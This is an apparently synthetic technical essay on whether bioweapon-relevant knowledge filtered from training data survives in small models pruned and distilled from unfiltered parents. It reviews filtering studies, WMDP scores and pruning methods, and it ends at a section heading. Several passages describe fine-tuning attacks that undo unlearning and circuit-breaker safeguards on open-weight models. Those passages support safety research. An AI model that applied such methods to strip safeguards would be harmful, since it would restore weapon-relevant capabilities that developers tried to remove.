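# Hazardous Knowledge Passed from Large Models to Small Ones through Pruning and Inherited Weights

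## Data filtering and the assumption of random starting weights

A language model trained on ordinary web text picks up some knowledge that could help a person build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. One response is data filtering, in which the developer removes text on hazardous subjects from the training data so that the model never learns it. The evidence that this works comes from models that started with random weights, and therefore with no knowledge. But developers make many small models by pruning larger, already trained ones, so these models start with inherited weights.

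Suppose a developer has an 8-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text and wants a 4-billion-parameter version that runs on cheaper hardware. The developer deletes half of the large model and trains the remaining half on new text, from which a filter has removed every document on dangerous virology. The developer can truthfully say that all the text used to train the small model passed a safety filter. But the small model started with weights from the large model rather than random ones, so it may still retain some of what the large model learned from unfiltered text.

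The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Pretraining is the long first phase of training. An algorithm runs through billions or trillions of tokens and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. The loss measures the model's prediction error. The model picks up facts about subjects such as viruses during training, without anyone entering them directly, because they help it predict text, and this knowledge ends up spread across the weights. Fine-tuning continues the same process, usually for a much shorter time, on a model that has finished pretraining.

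Training can start from random initialization, where the weights are random numbers that hold no learned knowledge, or from a warm start, where they come from another trained model. The 4-billion-parameter model above got its warm start through pruning, which means removing weights, neurons, layers or other parts from a trained model (methods differ in how they pick the parts). The larger model is called the parent model and the smaller one the child model. Pruning damages a model, so developers retrain it afterward. They can use ordinary next-token prediction or distillation, in which a student model learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. The teacher is often the parent.

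### What filtering is for, and how WMDP scores it

Filtering is an alternative to the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. A developer can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge. These methods have often failed on open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites many earlier studies in which several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer undid such safeguards. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after one batch.) The hope behind filtering is that a model that never learned the material has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover, so the attacker would have to teach it from the beginning.

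To check whether a filter worked, researchers need a test of hazardous knowledge that is not itself a hazard. Much of this research relies on *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous facts rather than the facts themselves. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

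A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a weapon-maker would want from it. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may still be unable to put the facts together in the right order. For scale, the 34-billion-parameter Yi model, a capable open model of its day, scored 76.3% on the biology questions.

Clever guessing also inflates the scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, WMDP-Bio, with no knowledge of biology. So they made two stricter versions. One keeps 868 questions, after dropping those that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The other is a "cloze" version with 1,076 questions, in which the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer separately, without seeing the options together.

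### Results from models trained from scratch

*Deep Ignorance* is the main study of filtering as a defence for open-weight models. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more scientific papers and instruction-style text. In EleutherAI's blog version, the researchers say that only the training data differed between the models, which lets them attribute the differences in results to filtering.

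The filter starts with a list of 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. It flags any document containing two or more of them. The simple version removes every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase. The more selective version scores each flagged document with a classifier, which is a small model, and removes only those that the classifier also flags. The team tried the two versions in every combination across the two phases. MMLU, in the last column, is a general exam covering 57 subjects.

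| Filter in pretraining | Filter in final phase | WMDP-Bio, stricter multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms only | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |

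All four filtered models score at about chance on the cloze questions. They score well above chance on multiple choice, though some of that margin may come from test-taking skill that still works on the more strictly selected questions. Filtering barely changed their general knowledge. However, these models are weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the ordinary WMDP-Bio test.

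O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of papers the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. For comparison, the team protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. That safeguard failed after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. EleutherAI claims only resistance, not robustness, because enough good data would teach any model. It hopes to stop people who are short of data. Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using facts supplied in its prompt. When the researchers included a relevant abstract, the filtered models answered nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

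Researchers disagree about why the filtered models resist tampering for longer. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) studied the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that missing information is not the only cause, because the speed of recovery also depends on numerical properties of the weights that are unrelated to the information a model contains.

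Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, pretrained pairs of models from scratch for *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). One model in each pair trained on unfiltered data, and the other on data from which a classifier had removed harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered set was drawn from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Accuracy on WMDP was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. The paper's headline figure is a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant drop.

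One result from that project suggests some caution about filters in general. The most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the team added it as a second check on the real pretraining data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

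Both of these projects throw away whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead, partly because models learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents. Their classifier marks the tokens that belong to the unwanted subject. Training then ignores the model's errors on those tokens, so the weights aren't adjusted to predict them. A second version of the method also replaces the tokens with a blank placeholder. The models they could afford to train, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, are too weak to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology intact.

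At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered data could reach the same medical loss as one trained with the tokens replaced, using less than 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, a standard unlearning method, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it caught up with the unfiltered baseline. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many.

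Other recent results are less favorable to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again treated medicine as the unwanted subject. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to a fifth of the corpus, and trained models of up to a billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then measured how much fine-tuning on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. How quickly a model catches up is a common measure of how much it was missing. The billion-parameter model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, after pretraining on about 20 billion.

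That looks hard to square with resistance to 305 million tokens. Part of the explanation is probably that loss counts every token, including the stock phrasing of a medical abstract, so a model can close much of the gap in loss without learning the particular facts needed to answer a WMDP question. The models also differ in size, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the most efficient fine-tuning settings for each model, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used one learning rate. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the 305 million figure as a general property of filtered models. The resistance also doesn't extend to every kind of model. For protein language models, which train on protein sequences rather than text, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that reversing the effects of filtering takes relatively few resources.

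### What changes with a warm start

Every text model in these experiments began from random weights, so all of its training text was filtered, though some of the targeted material slipped through. For the 4-billion-parameter child, filtering covers only the most recent part of its training. A figure such as the 7,000-fold slowdown measures how much the filter impeded learning. Much of that learning had already taken place in the child's parent, so the child's remaining knowledge depends on how much of it pruning and retraining destroy.

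*Deep Ignorance* comes close to testing this, but no model in the table above combines unfiltered pretraining with a filtered final phase. All four filtered models had a filter in place from the first token. The team did release a copy of the unfiltered model as it stood after 500 billion tokens, so the run is still possible. It would show how 50 billion tokens of filtered text affect knowledge the model already has, though it would not involve pruning. No published experiment appears to have pruned an unfiltered parent, retrained the child on filtered text and then measured the child's hazardous knowledge.

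Besides attacking its models with hazardous papers, the same study fine-tuned them on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles not specifically related to biological threats. The filtered models learned nothing from WikiText that helped them on WMDP-Bio, but the unfiltered model with circuit breaking soon began to answer the questions again. The harmless text had not taught it the answers, so they must still have been in the weights, and the new training had weakened the safeguard that suppressed them. A child model loses many of its weights and then gets far more retraining than this, so the result does not predict what would happen to one. It is still evidence against the assumption that training on clean data last is enough to remove hazardous knowledge.

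Rosati and colleagues make a related point mathematically. They treat training as a process that turns starting weights and a sample of text into final weights, Θ. They then ask how much the final weights reveal about D, a set of harmful documents that might have been in the sample. They measure this with the mutual information I(D; Θ), which is zero when knowing one gives an observer no information about the other. If the filter removes all of D, then I(D; Θ) = 0. This holds even when the starting weights come from a pretrained model, as long as those weights do not depend on D. Even when I(D; Θ) = 0, they note, the features in a pretrained model can support the harmful task, because the model learned related things from other text.

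Even the condition fails when the parent is unfiltered. If the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the documents that the filter later removes from the child's training data, the child's starting weights depend on D. There is then no guarantee that the information is zero, let alone that the knowledge is gone.

A developer could avoid inheriting hazardous knowledge by starting the small model from random weights, but training it that way takes a lot of compute. One *Deep Ignorance* run took about 15,600 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, or five days on 128 of them. Filtering accounts for little of this, since even the heaviest version of the filter added only 0.83% to the compute. Starting from random weights also gives up the parent's harmless knowledge, which developers prune a parent to keep.

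### Inherited weights and teacher outputs

A parent's knowledge can reach a child in two ways. The first is through the weights, because after pruning and before any retraining, the child already holds part of what the parent learned. The second is through the teacher's outputs, if the developer retrains by distillation. The filter limits which passages go into the teacher but doesn't change the teacher's knowledge. For each position in the filtered text, the teacher supplies probabilities for all possible next tokens, and those probabilities depend on everything the teacher trained on, including documents the filter would have removed.

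A small model can get hazardous knowledge from its inherited weights or from a teacher's outputs, and developers can remove either source without removing the other. Retraining by next-token prediction on filtered text removes the teacher but keeps the inherited weights. Distilling into a student with random starting weights keeps the teacher but removes the inherited weights. Lee and colleagues tried this in 2025 with models of up to 500 million parameters. According to Rathi and Radford, the result was that a student trained from scratch on the outputs of a teacher that had undergone unlearning can match a model trained only on harmless data.

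Unlearned models tend to keep knowledge that a little fine-tuning brings back. If Lee's teacher was typical, much of the knowledge it still held never reached the student through its outputs. A child model pruned from the same teacher would have inherited its weights and the hidden knowledge in them. The subject here is inherited weights, but the teacher's outputs also matter when developers prune a child from a parent and then retrain it with that parent as the teacher.

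## How a small model is cut from a larger one

Many developers now prune language models with some version of Minitron, a procedure from the chip company NVIDIA. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) used it in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* to make models of about 8 and 4 billion parameters from a parent model, Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion. They ran a small sample of text through the parent, scored each part of the network by how active it was, and deleted the lowest-scoring parts. Then they trained what was left to reproduce the parent's output probabilities.

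Pruning is attractive because it saves training compute. Each pruned model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than a model of the same size trained from scratch. The researchers estimate that this cut the compute needed to train the whole family of three models by a factor of 1.8.

### What there is to cut

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, is a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. In Nemotron-4 15B, the list has 6,144 numbers. This length is called the hidden dimension, and each position in the list is an embedding channel. Each layer has two main parts. The attention heads, 48 per layer in this model, move information from one token to another. The feed-forward block, or MLP, contains 24,576 neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the list and, depending on the result, adds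 a fixed pattern back into the list.

Depth pruning removes whole layers, and width pruning removes heads, neurons or channels from every layer. Both are forms of structured pruning, so the result is a smaller ordinary model. Unstructured pruning instead sets individual weights to zero. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (Kinas, Ociepa et al., 2026) surveys the main ways of choosing those weights. The oldest method removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a later method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its usual input, |w| · ‖x‖, so it can keep a small weight on a strong input. A model with zeros scattered through it needs special software or chips to run faster. The model families described below all use structured pruning.

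### Scoring the parts

The text sample that developers use for scoring is the calibration data. Muralidharan and colleagues drew 1,024 samples at random from the parent's training set of 8 trillion tokens and ran them through the parent without changing any weights. For every part i of the network, they recorded an activation aᵢ on each token:

- for an attention head, the length of the vector it outputs
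- for a neuron, its input multiplied by its row of weights
- for an embedding channel, its value after layer normalization, a step that rescales the list of numbers

This gives millions of activations for each part, and the researchers had to reduce them to one score. They tried nine ways of doing so. The one they adopted takes the average size of the activation over the T tokens of each sample, then squares these averages, adds them up over all the samples and takes the square root:

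Fᵢ = √( Σⱼ ( (1/T) · Σₜ |aᵢ(j, t)| )² )

Here j indexes the samples and t indexes the tokens in each sample. A part scores high if it is active, on average, across much of the calibration text. An embedding channel runs through the whole network, so the researchers add up its scores from all the layers.

Other methods use gradients, the quantities used to update weights during training, to estimate how much the loss would rise if a part were removed. Muralidharan and colleagues avoided gradients because computing them for a large model takes too much memory.

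Whole layers need a different kind of score. One option is to delete a layer, measure how much worse the model predicts the calibration text, and put the layer back. A cheaper one, called block importance, compares the list of numbers entering layer i with the list leaving it:

BIᵢ = 1 − average cosine similarity of xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a layer that hardly changes its input scores close to zero and is an early candidate for removal.

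### Trimming and retraining

The scores give a ranking, but the developer still has to choose the child's shape. For the 8-billion-parameter child, the team listed the 15 shapes that fitted the size limit, retrained each briefly on 1.8 billion tokens, and continued with the best. It has all 32 of the parent's layers and all 48 heads in each, but only 4,096 of the 6,144 channels and 16,384 of the 24,576 neurons per layer. Removing channels and neurons means deleting rows and columns from the weight matrices. Each feed-forward matrix loses a third of its rows and a third of its columns, so it keeps about 44% of its weights. Those weights start with the values they had in the parent.

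Attention heads are an exception. When the team removed heads, as it did for the 4-billion-parameter child, it tried to preserve some of their function. It replaced a kept head hₖ with hₖ + (hₖ − hᵣ), where hᵣ is a removed head, so part of the removed head's contribution carries over into the child.

A freshly cut model is nearly useless until it is retrained. In tests at the 8-billion-parameter size, the average loss straight after the cut was 7.18, equivalent to a typical probability of about 0.0008 for the correct next token. After only 1.8 billion tokens of retraining, a model with the same kind of cut reached a loss of 2.05, or a probability of about 0.13.

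For this retraining, the researchers used distillation with the uncut parent as the teacher. At each position in the text, the parent gives every possible next token v a probability P(v), and the child gives it a probability C(v). The loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averaged over the T positions:

L = (1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ P(v) · log( P(v) / C(v) )

The forward KL divergence is zero when the parent and child give every token the same probability. "Forward" means that the parent's probabilities weight the sum, so the loss is large wherever the child gives a low probability to a token that is likely under the parent. If the parent gives a token 0.6 and the child gives it 0.2, that token adds 0.6 × log 3, or about 0.66. The formula doesn't use the token that actually came next in the text. When Muralidharan and colleagues added the ordinary next-token loss, the results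 were slightly worse.

Cutting a model from 15.6 billion to about 4 billion parameters removes 73% of its weights. The team got better results by pruning in two rounds, first to 8 billion parameters and then to 4 billion, and retraining after each round with the original model as the teacher. Pruning the parent after its last phase of training also worked better than pruning it after an earlier phase. Developers often save their best text for the last phases, so the child inherits weights already trained on it.

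### How other developers have changed the procedure

Muralidharan and colleagues had the parent's training data, which most people who prune an open-weight model lack. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues pruned two parents trained on private datasets, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B. They found that a parent makes a poor teacher on text unlike its own training data, so they fine-tuned each parent on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's data, a step they call teacher correction. Pruning the corrected parent worked about as well as pruning the original and correcting the teacher during distillation.

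Their situation is close to that of the developer with a filtered dataset and an 8-billion-parameter parent. They controlled the child's training text but couldn't inspect the parent's. With filtered text, teacher correction would also train the parent on another 100 billion clean tokens before or during the child's retraining.

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral made three smaller models from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. Mistral cut the model to 14 billion parameters and retrained it, then repeated the process on each resulting model to reach 8 billion and then 3 billion. Mistral calls this method Cascade Distillation. Mistral Small 3.1 was the teacher at every stage of pretraining, and the only loss was the forward KL divergence.

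Mistral's scores differ from NVIDIA's. A layer's score is the length of its output divided by the length of its input, averaged over the calibration text. For a neuron, Mistral averages the size of its output after the activation function, which in this design is |SiLU(W₁x) · W₃x|. (SiLU is a smooth function that pushes most negative inputs close to zero.) For channels, Mistral uses principal component analysis instead of a ranking. This finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Mistral then rotates the whole network so that those directions come first, and the child keeps only as many as fit its width.

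The paper notes that the whole process can be seen as continual pretraining of the parent, with pruning along the way. The models make a single pass through the training data, each smaller model continuing where the larger one stopped. On this view, the 3-billion-parameter model is the parent at a later point in its training, with most of its weights removed. A filter added at the first pruning would then act like one switched on in the middle of a long pretraining run, which is the case *Deep Ignorance* does not cover.

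*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), a later NVIDIA paper, describes removing layers first and reducing width second. The parent model has 12 billion parameters and 62 layers, some of which use a design called Mamba in place of attention. To score a layer, the team temporarily removed it and measured the squared change in the model's logits, the raw outputs it turns into probabilities. They deleted the layer that mattered least and scored the rest again, repeating this until 56 were left. They retrained this base model on about 120 billion tokens, then cut the width from 5,120 to 4,480 channels and from 20,480 to 15,680 neurons per layer. They then retrained it on about 360 billion more tokens, plus another 2.5 billion for long documents. The result has just under 9 billion parameters. All of the retraining text for the base model came from the parent's pretraining data.

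KT, a Korean telecommunications company, used an intermediate model because, according to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), a very small student learns badly from a much larger teacher. KT cut its 11.5-billion-parameter parent to about 5 billion, retrained it, and used both models in turn as teachers for the final 2.3-billion-parameter model, Mi:dm 2.0 Mini. KT had made the parent by training an 8-billion-parameter model from random weights, copying a run of its middle layers to bring the total from 32 to 48, and training it further. Some weights in Mini were therefore first trained on the 8-billion-parameter model's text, before the enlargement and the two cuts.

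Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models in *Llama 3.2* (2024) by pruning Llama 3.1 8B in a single step. It then retrained them using the outputs of both that model and the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The small models inherited weights only from the 8B model. Meta gives few details of how it chose what to remove.

According to the Llama 3.2 model card hosted by NVIDIA, Meta tested whether the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 would help someone carry out an attack with chemical or biological weapons. Meta decided that these tests also covered the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, which the card calls "smaller and less capable derivatives". The larger models' results are a reasonable upper limit on what the small models can do when released, but they don't measure how much hazardous knowledge each small model kept.

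Smaller teams have also adopted the procedure. In 2026 the Polish group Bielik.AI, working with NVIDIA, removed a third of its 11-billion-parameter model by cutting it from 50 layers to 40 and from 14,336 neurons per layer to 11,264. Kinas and colleagues considered ten shapes for the smaller model and found that one about the same size as the chosen one, but cut only in width, trained unstably.

### Removing and merging experts

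Some larger models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model has many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Developers can therefore also shrink these models by removing experts. In *SlimQwen*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut Qwen3-Next-80A3B from 80 billion parameters to 23 billion by reducing its depth, width and number of experts. The number of parameters used for any one token fell from about 3 billion to about 2 billion.

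They compared several scores for experts. The simplest is frequency, the share of calibration tokens for which the router picks expert i. Another, REAP, averages the strength of the expert's contribution, but only over the set Xᵢ of tokens that the router sent to it:

REAPᵢ = (1/|Xᵢ|) · Σ zᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, summed over x in Xᵢ

Here zᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives the expert, and ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output. The difference matters for rare subjects. An expert that the router picks for only one token in 10,000, but that has a large effect each time, has a frequency score of 0.0001 and would be among the first removed. Its REAP score could be the highest in the layer, because that score counts only the tokens that reached the expert.

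A removed expert can also contribute to the smaller model through merging. Tang and colleagues fill half the places with the highest-scoring experts, unchanged, and the other half with merged experts, each a weighted average of two from the parent. Each expert's share of the average is proportional to its importance score, so an expert that scores a hundredth as much as its partner makes up about 1% of the mixture.

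After 400 billion tokens of retraining, the choice of which experts to prune or merge with these one-step methods made little difference to benchmark results. Those results measure general ability, so two small models with equal average scores may still have lost different rare facts. Tang and colleagues also disagree with NVIDIA about the training loss. They got better results, especially on tests of knowledge, by adding next-token prediction to distillation.

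*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) describes selecting and merging experts into a single ordinary network with no router, then distilling from the original mixture. It also describes SlimMoE, which keeps every expert but removes neurons inside each one.

### How much retraining the children receive

The table shows how much each cut removed and how much retraining followed. The shares removed are calculated from total parameter counts, some of which are rounded.

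| Parent → child | Share removed | Retraining tokens | Parent's pretraining tokens | What the developer discloses about the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B → Minitron 8B | 47% | 94 billion | 8 trillion | Retraining text comes from the parent's own datasets |
| Nemotron-4 15B → Minitron 4B, via 8B | 73% | 94 billion | 8 trillion | Same |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 4.5B | 44% | 94 billion | 15 trillion | Parent's data private; NVIDIA dataset for retraining |
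| Mistral NeMo 12B → 8.4B | 31% | 380 billion | – | Parent's data private; NVIDIA dataset for retraining |
| Nemotron Nano 2 12B → 9B | 26% | about 480 billion | 20 trillion | Detailed account; most of the data released |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | up to 9 trillion | 15 trillion | "Publicly available online data" |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.2 1B | 85% | up to 9 trillion | 15 trillion | Same |
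| Mistral Small 3.1 24B → 14B, 8B, 3B | 42%, 67%, 88% | 1 to 3 trillion | – | Text, and text mixed with images |
| Mi:dm 2.0 11.5B → 2.3B, via 5B | 80% | – | – | Types of source, their shares and the filtering steps |
| Bielik 11B → 7.35B | 33% | 8 million text samples | – | Polish and English text |
| Qwen3-Next 80B → 23B | 71% | 400 billion in the comparisons | – | The team's own training data |

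Each round of retraining for the Minitron models uses about 1.2% as many tokens as the parent's pretraining. The figure is 0.6% for the pruned Llama 3.1 and about 2.4% for Nemotron Nano 2. KT reports compute instead of tokens, and training its 2.3-billion-parameter model took 2.6% of the compute used to train its parent. Llama 3.2 is far higher, at up to 60%.

If a developer had filtered all the retraining text in these projects but none of the parents' text, filtered text would make up about 1.2% of the tokens used to train Minitron 8B and its parent. For Llama 3.2, the share could be as much as 37%. A statement that a small model "trained on filtered data" is therefore hard to interpret without the parent's token count. Token counts are only a rough guide, because text late in training can affect a model more or less than the same amount early on.

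Disclosure of the parent model's training data varies just as much. NVIDIA released more than 6 trillion tokens of the training text for Nemotron Nano 2's parent, so outsiders can search much of it for hazardous material. Even the people who pruned Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo could not search the text those models were trained on.

### Calibration data and rare knowledge

Pruning neurons by their average activation can remove those that respond to rare subjects. Suppose one neuron responds only to a technical term in virology. It outputs 5 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on all the others, so its average is 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0005, while an ordinary neuron averages 0.3. If the developer removes the lowest-scoring third of the neurons, the virology neuron will be among them, even though it responds much more strongly than an ordinary neuron when the term appears.

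Suppose the parent stores another fact about virology in small contributions from 500 ordinary neurons, which also respond to text about farming, cooking and football. Their average response is around 0.3 because those subjects are common, regardless of how much the neurons contribute to virology. Pruning therefore keeps most of them, and the smaller model retains most of the fact.

The first case depends heavily on how a developer averages the activations. If the calibration data consist of 1,024 samples of 4,000 tokens, the virology neuron fires about 410 times. When no sample contains more than one of these firings, the ordinary neuron's Minitron score is about 380 times higher. When they all fall in one sample, squaring the sample averages narrows the gap to about 19 times. Squaring every activation before adding them up would narrow it further, to 6 times. Muralidharan and colleagues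 tested that last method too. It gave the model a loss of 8.73 immediately after the cut, against 7.18 for the method they chose, and the loss was still higher after a short retraining. In this example, the score that better preserved average predictions also ranks a rare but strong neuron further below an ordinary one.

A neuron's score also depends on whether it is measured before or after its activation function. The example of the invented neuron, which outputs 0 most of the time, fits the formula for Nemotron Nano 2, where NVIDIA measures after the function. The formula printed in the 2024 paper uses the value before it, which can be large and negative even when the neuron is about to output 0. Because the score ignores the sign, a mostly silent neuron could rank high and stay in the child.

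Calibration data determine which subjects count as rare. To reach an average of 0.3, the virology neuron would have to fire on 6% of all calibration tokens. If it fired on one in ten tokens of virology text, 60% of the sample would have to be virology, so a modest change in the mixture wouldn't keep it from being pruned. The choice of text has more effect on parts close to the cutoff and on scores such as REAP. If no calibration token reaches an expert, there is nothing to average, and the developer has no evidence that the expert does anything.

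Developers' choices of sample text differ widely. Minitron uses a random sample of the parent's training text, so each subject appears in proportion to its share of that text. *Deep Ignorance* used a term list that flagged pretraining documents at a rate implying that about 86 of 1,024 random samples would contain vocabulary from hazardous biology, though many of those would be harmless. KT took its 1,024 examples from the second stage of the parent's training, for which it had selected high-quality text and strengthened coverage of Korean and scientific subjects. Those examples probably favor neurons that respond to science more than a random sample of all the parent's training text would.

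Some methods for pruning mixtures of experts calibrate on a single skill. The method in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) keeps the experts that together best reproduce a layer's original output on text from the target field, such as mathematics or programming, then adjusts their weights to make up for the missing experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares its own method with one that scores neurons on either school mathematics problems or short Python exercises. With half the neurons removed, both versions of that method did worse across 11 tasks than the paper's own, although the calibration text was not the only difference. An expert that mainly handles biology is unlikely to score highly on Python exercises.

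Developers can also use tests instead of calibration text to decide what to remove, and the choice of test likewise shapes the smaller model. Sreenivas and colleagues compared two ways of removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing scattered layers that each had a low score gave the better prediction loss, but the resulting model did no better than chance on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Removing one continuous block gave a better Winogrande result, so they chose the block, whereas choosing by loss would have produced a different model of the same size.

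A developer could run the calibration text through the same filter as the retraining text. In the example above, the virology neuron's average would fall from 0.0005 to zero, but the neuron would be pruned with or without the filter. The 500 shared neurons would keep nearly the same scores, because those scores come mainly from text about farming, cooking and football.

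## Which knowledge is lost when weights are removed

Pruned models lose some abilities much sooner than others, but studies seem to disagree about which go first. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, found that models forget facts well before they lose the ability to use information in a prompt. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, found that compressed models keep most of their factual knowledge but lose much of their ability to reason. The child of an unfiltered parent may lose a lot of hazardous knowledge before any retraining if pruning destroys facts early, but it starts with most of that knowledge if facts survive best.

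Jin and colleagues pruned six models of up to 33 billion parameters without retraining them. They mainly used SparseGPT, a method that sets individual weights to zero and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. They then asked the models trivia questions and accepted only exact matches. Accuracy stayed within 5% of the original with up to 30% of the weights removed on the TriviaQA dataset, and up to 40% on WebQuestions. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the limit for staying within 5% rose to 50% or 60%, depending on the dataset. In a further test, the passage gave a made-up answer that contradicted the real one, and the models could still find it in the passage with 70% of their weights removed.

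The same pattern appeared in comparisons between large models and smaller ones trained separately. Poor recall may therefore depend as much on a model's size as on pruning.

Experiments with a cruder method support the same conclusion. *The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023) removed the weights closest to zero from models such as BERT and tested the models on fill-in-the-blank facts. They lost little knowledge with up to 30% of their weights removed, but lost it rapidly beyond 50%.

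Von Rad and colleagues tested seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. When they removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda, the model kept 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score. They also tested two Minitron models that Sreenivas and colleagues had pruned from the same model and retrained by distillation. The one with half its layers removed kept 92% of the original model's knowledge score and 47% of its reasoning score.

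Part of the disagreement comes from how von Rad and colleagues calculate these percentages. They divide the compressed model's accuracy by the original's and average the result over several tests. The knowledge tests are all multiple choice, so guessing earns points. Llama scores 61.4% on MMLU, so a compressed version that guessed every answer and got 25% right would appear to keep 41% of Llama's knowledge. Subtracting 25 points from both scores before dividing gives a fairer comparison. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, needs no correction because the model has to work out each answer itself. The shares below are calculated from the accuracies in *UNICOMP*.

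| Original model | Compression | MMLU kept, raw | MMLU kept, above chance | GSM8K kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wanda, half the weights | 66% | 43% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SparseGPT, half the weights | 79% | 64% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Minitron, fewer layers, retrained | 99% | 99% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Minitron, narrower layers, retrained | 94% | 91% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wanda, half the weights | 93% | 90% | 87% |
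| Qwen 2.5 7B | SparseGPT, half the weights | 93% | 89% | 86% |

For Qwen, the correction leaves almost no difference between the two tests. For Llama without retraining, it narrows the gap, but the maths score still falls more. The Minitron children show a large gap with or without the correction. They may be at a disadvantage on maths because the released versions, unlike the original Llama in this comparison, have not had instruction training.

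The reasoning score has a similar flaw. It includes GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which the original Llama scored 33.3% and the Wanda-pruned version scored 23.3%, slightly below chance. The reasoning score therefore counts the pruned model as keeping 70% of the original's ability on this test, even though it did no better than guessing.

Studies also label the same tests differently, which adds to the confusion. Von Rad and colleagues count ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA as tests of knowledge, while Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, count them as tests of reasoning. Both groups found that pruned models do fairly well on these tests, all of which only require the model to choose an answer.

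### One order of loss under seven kinds of damage

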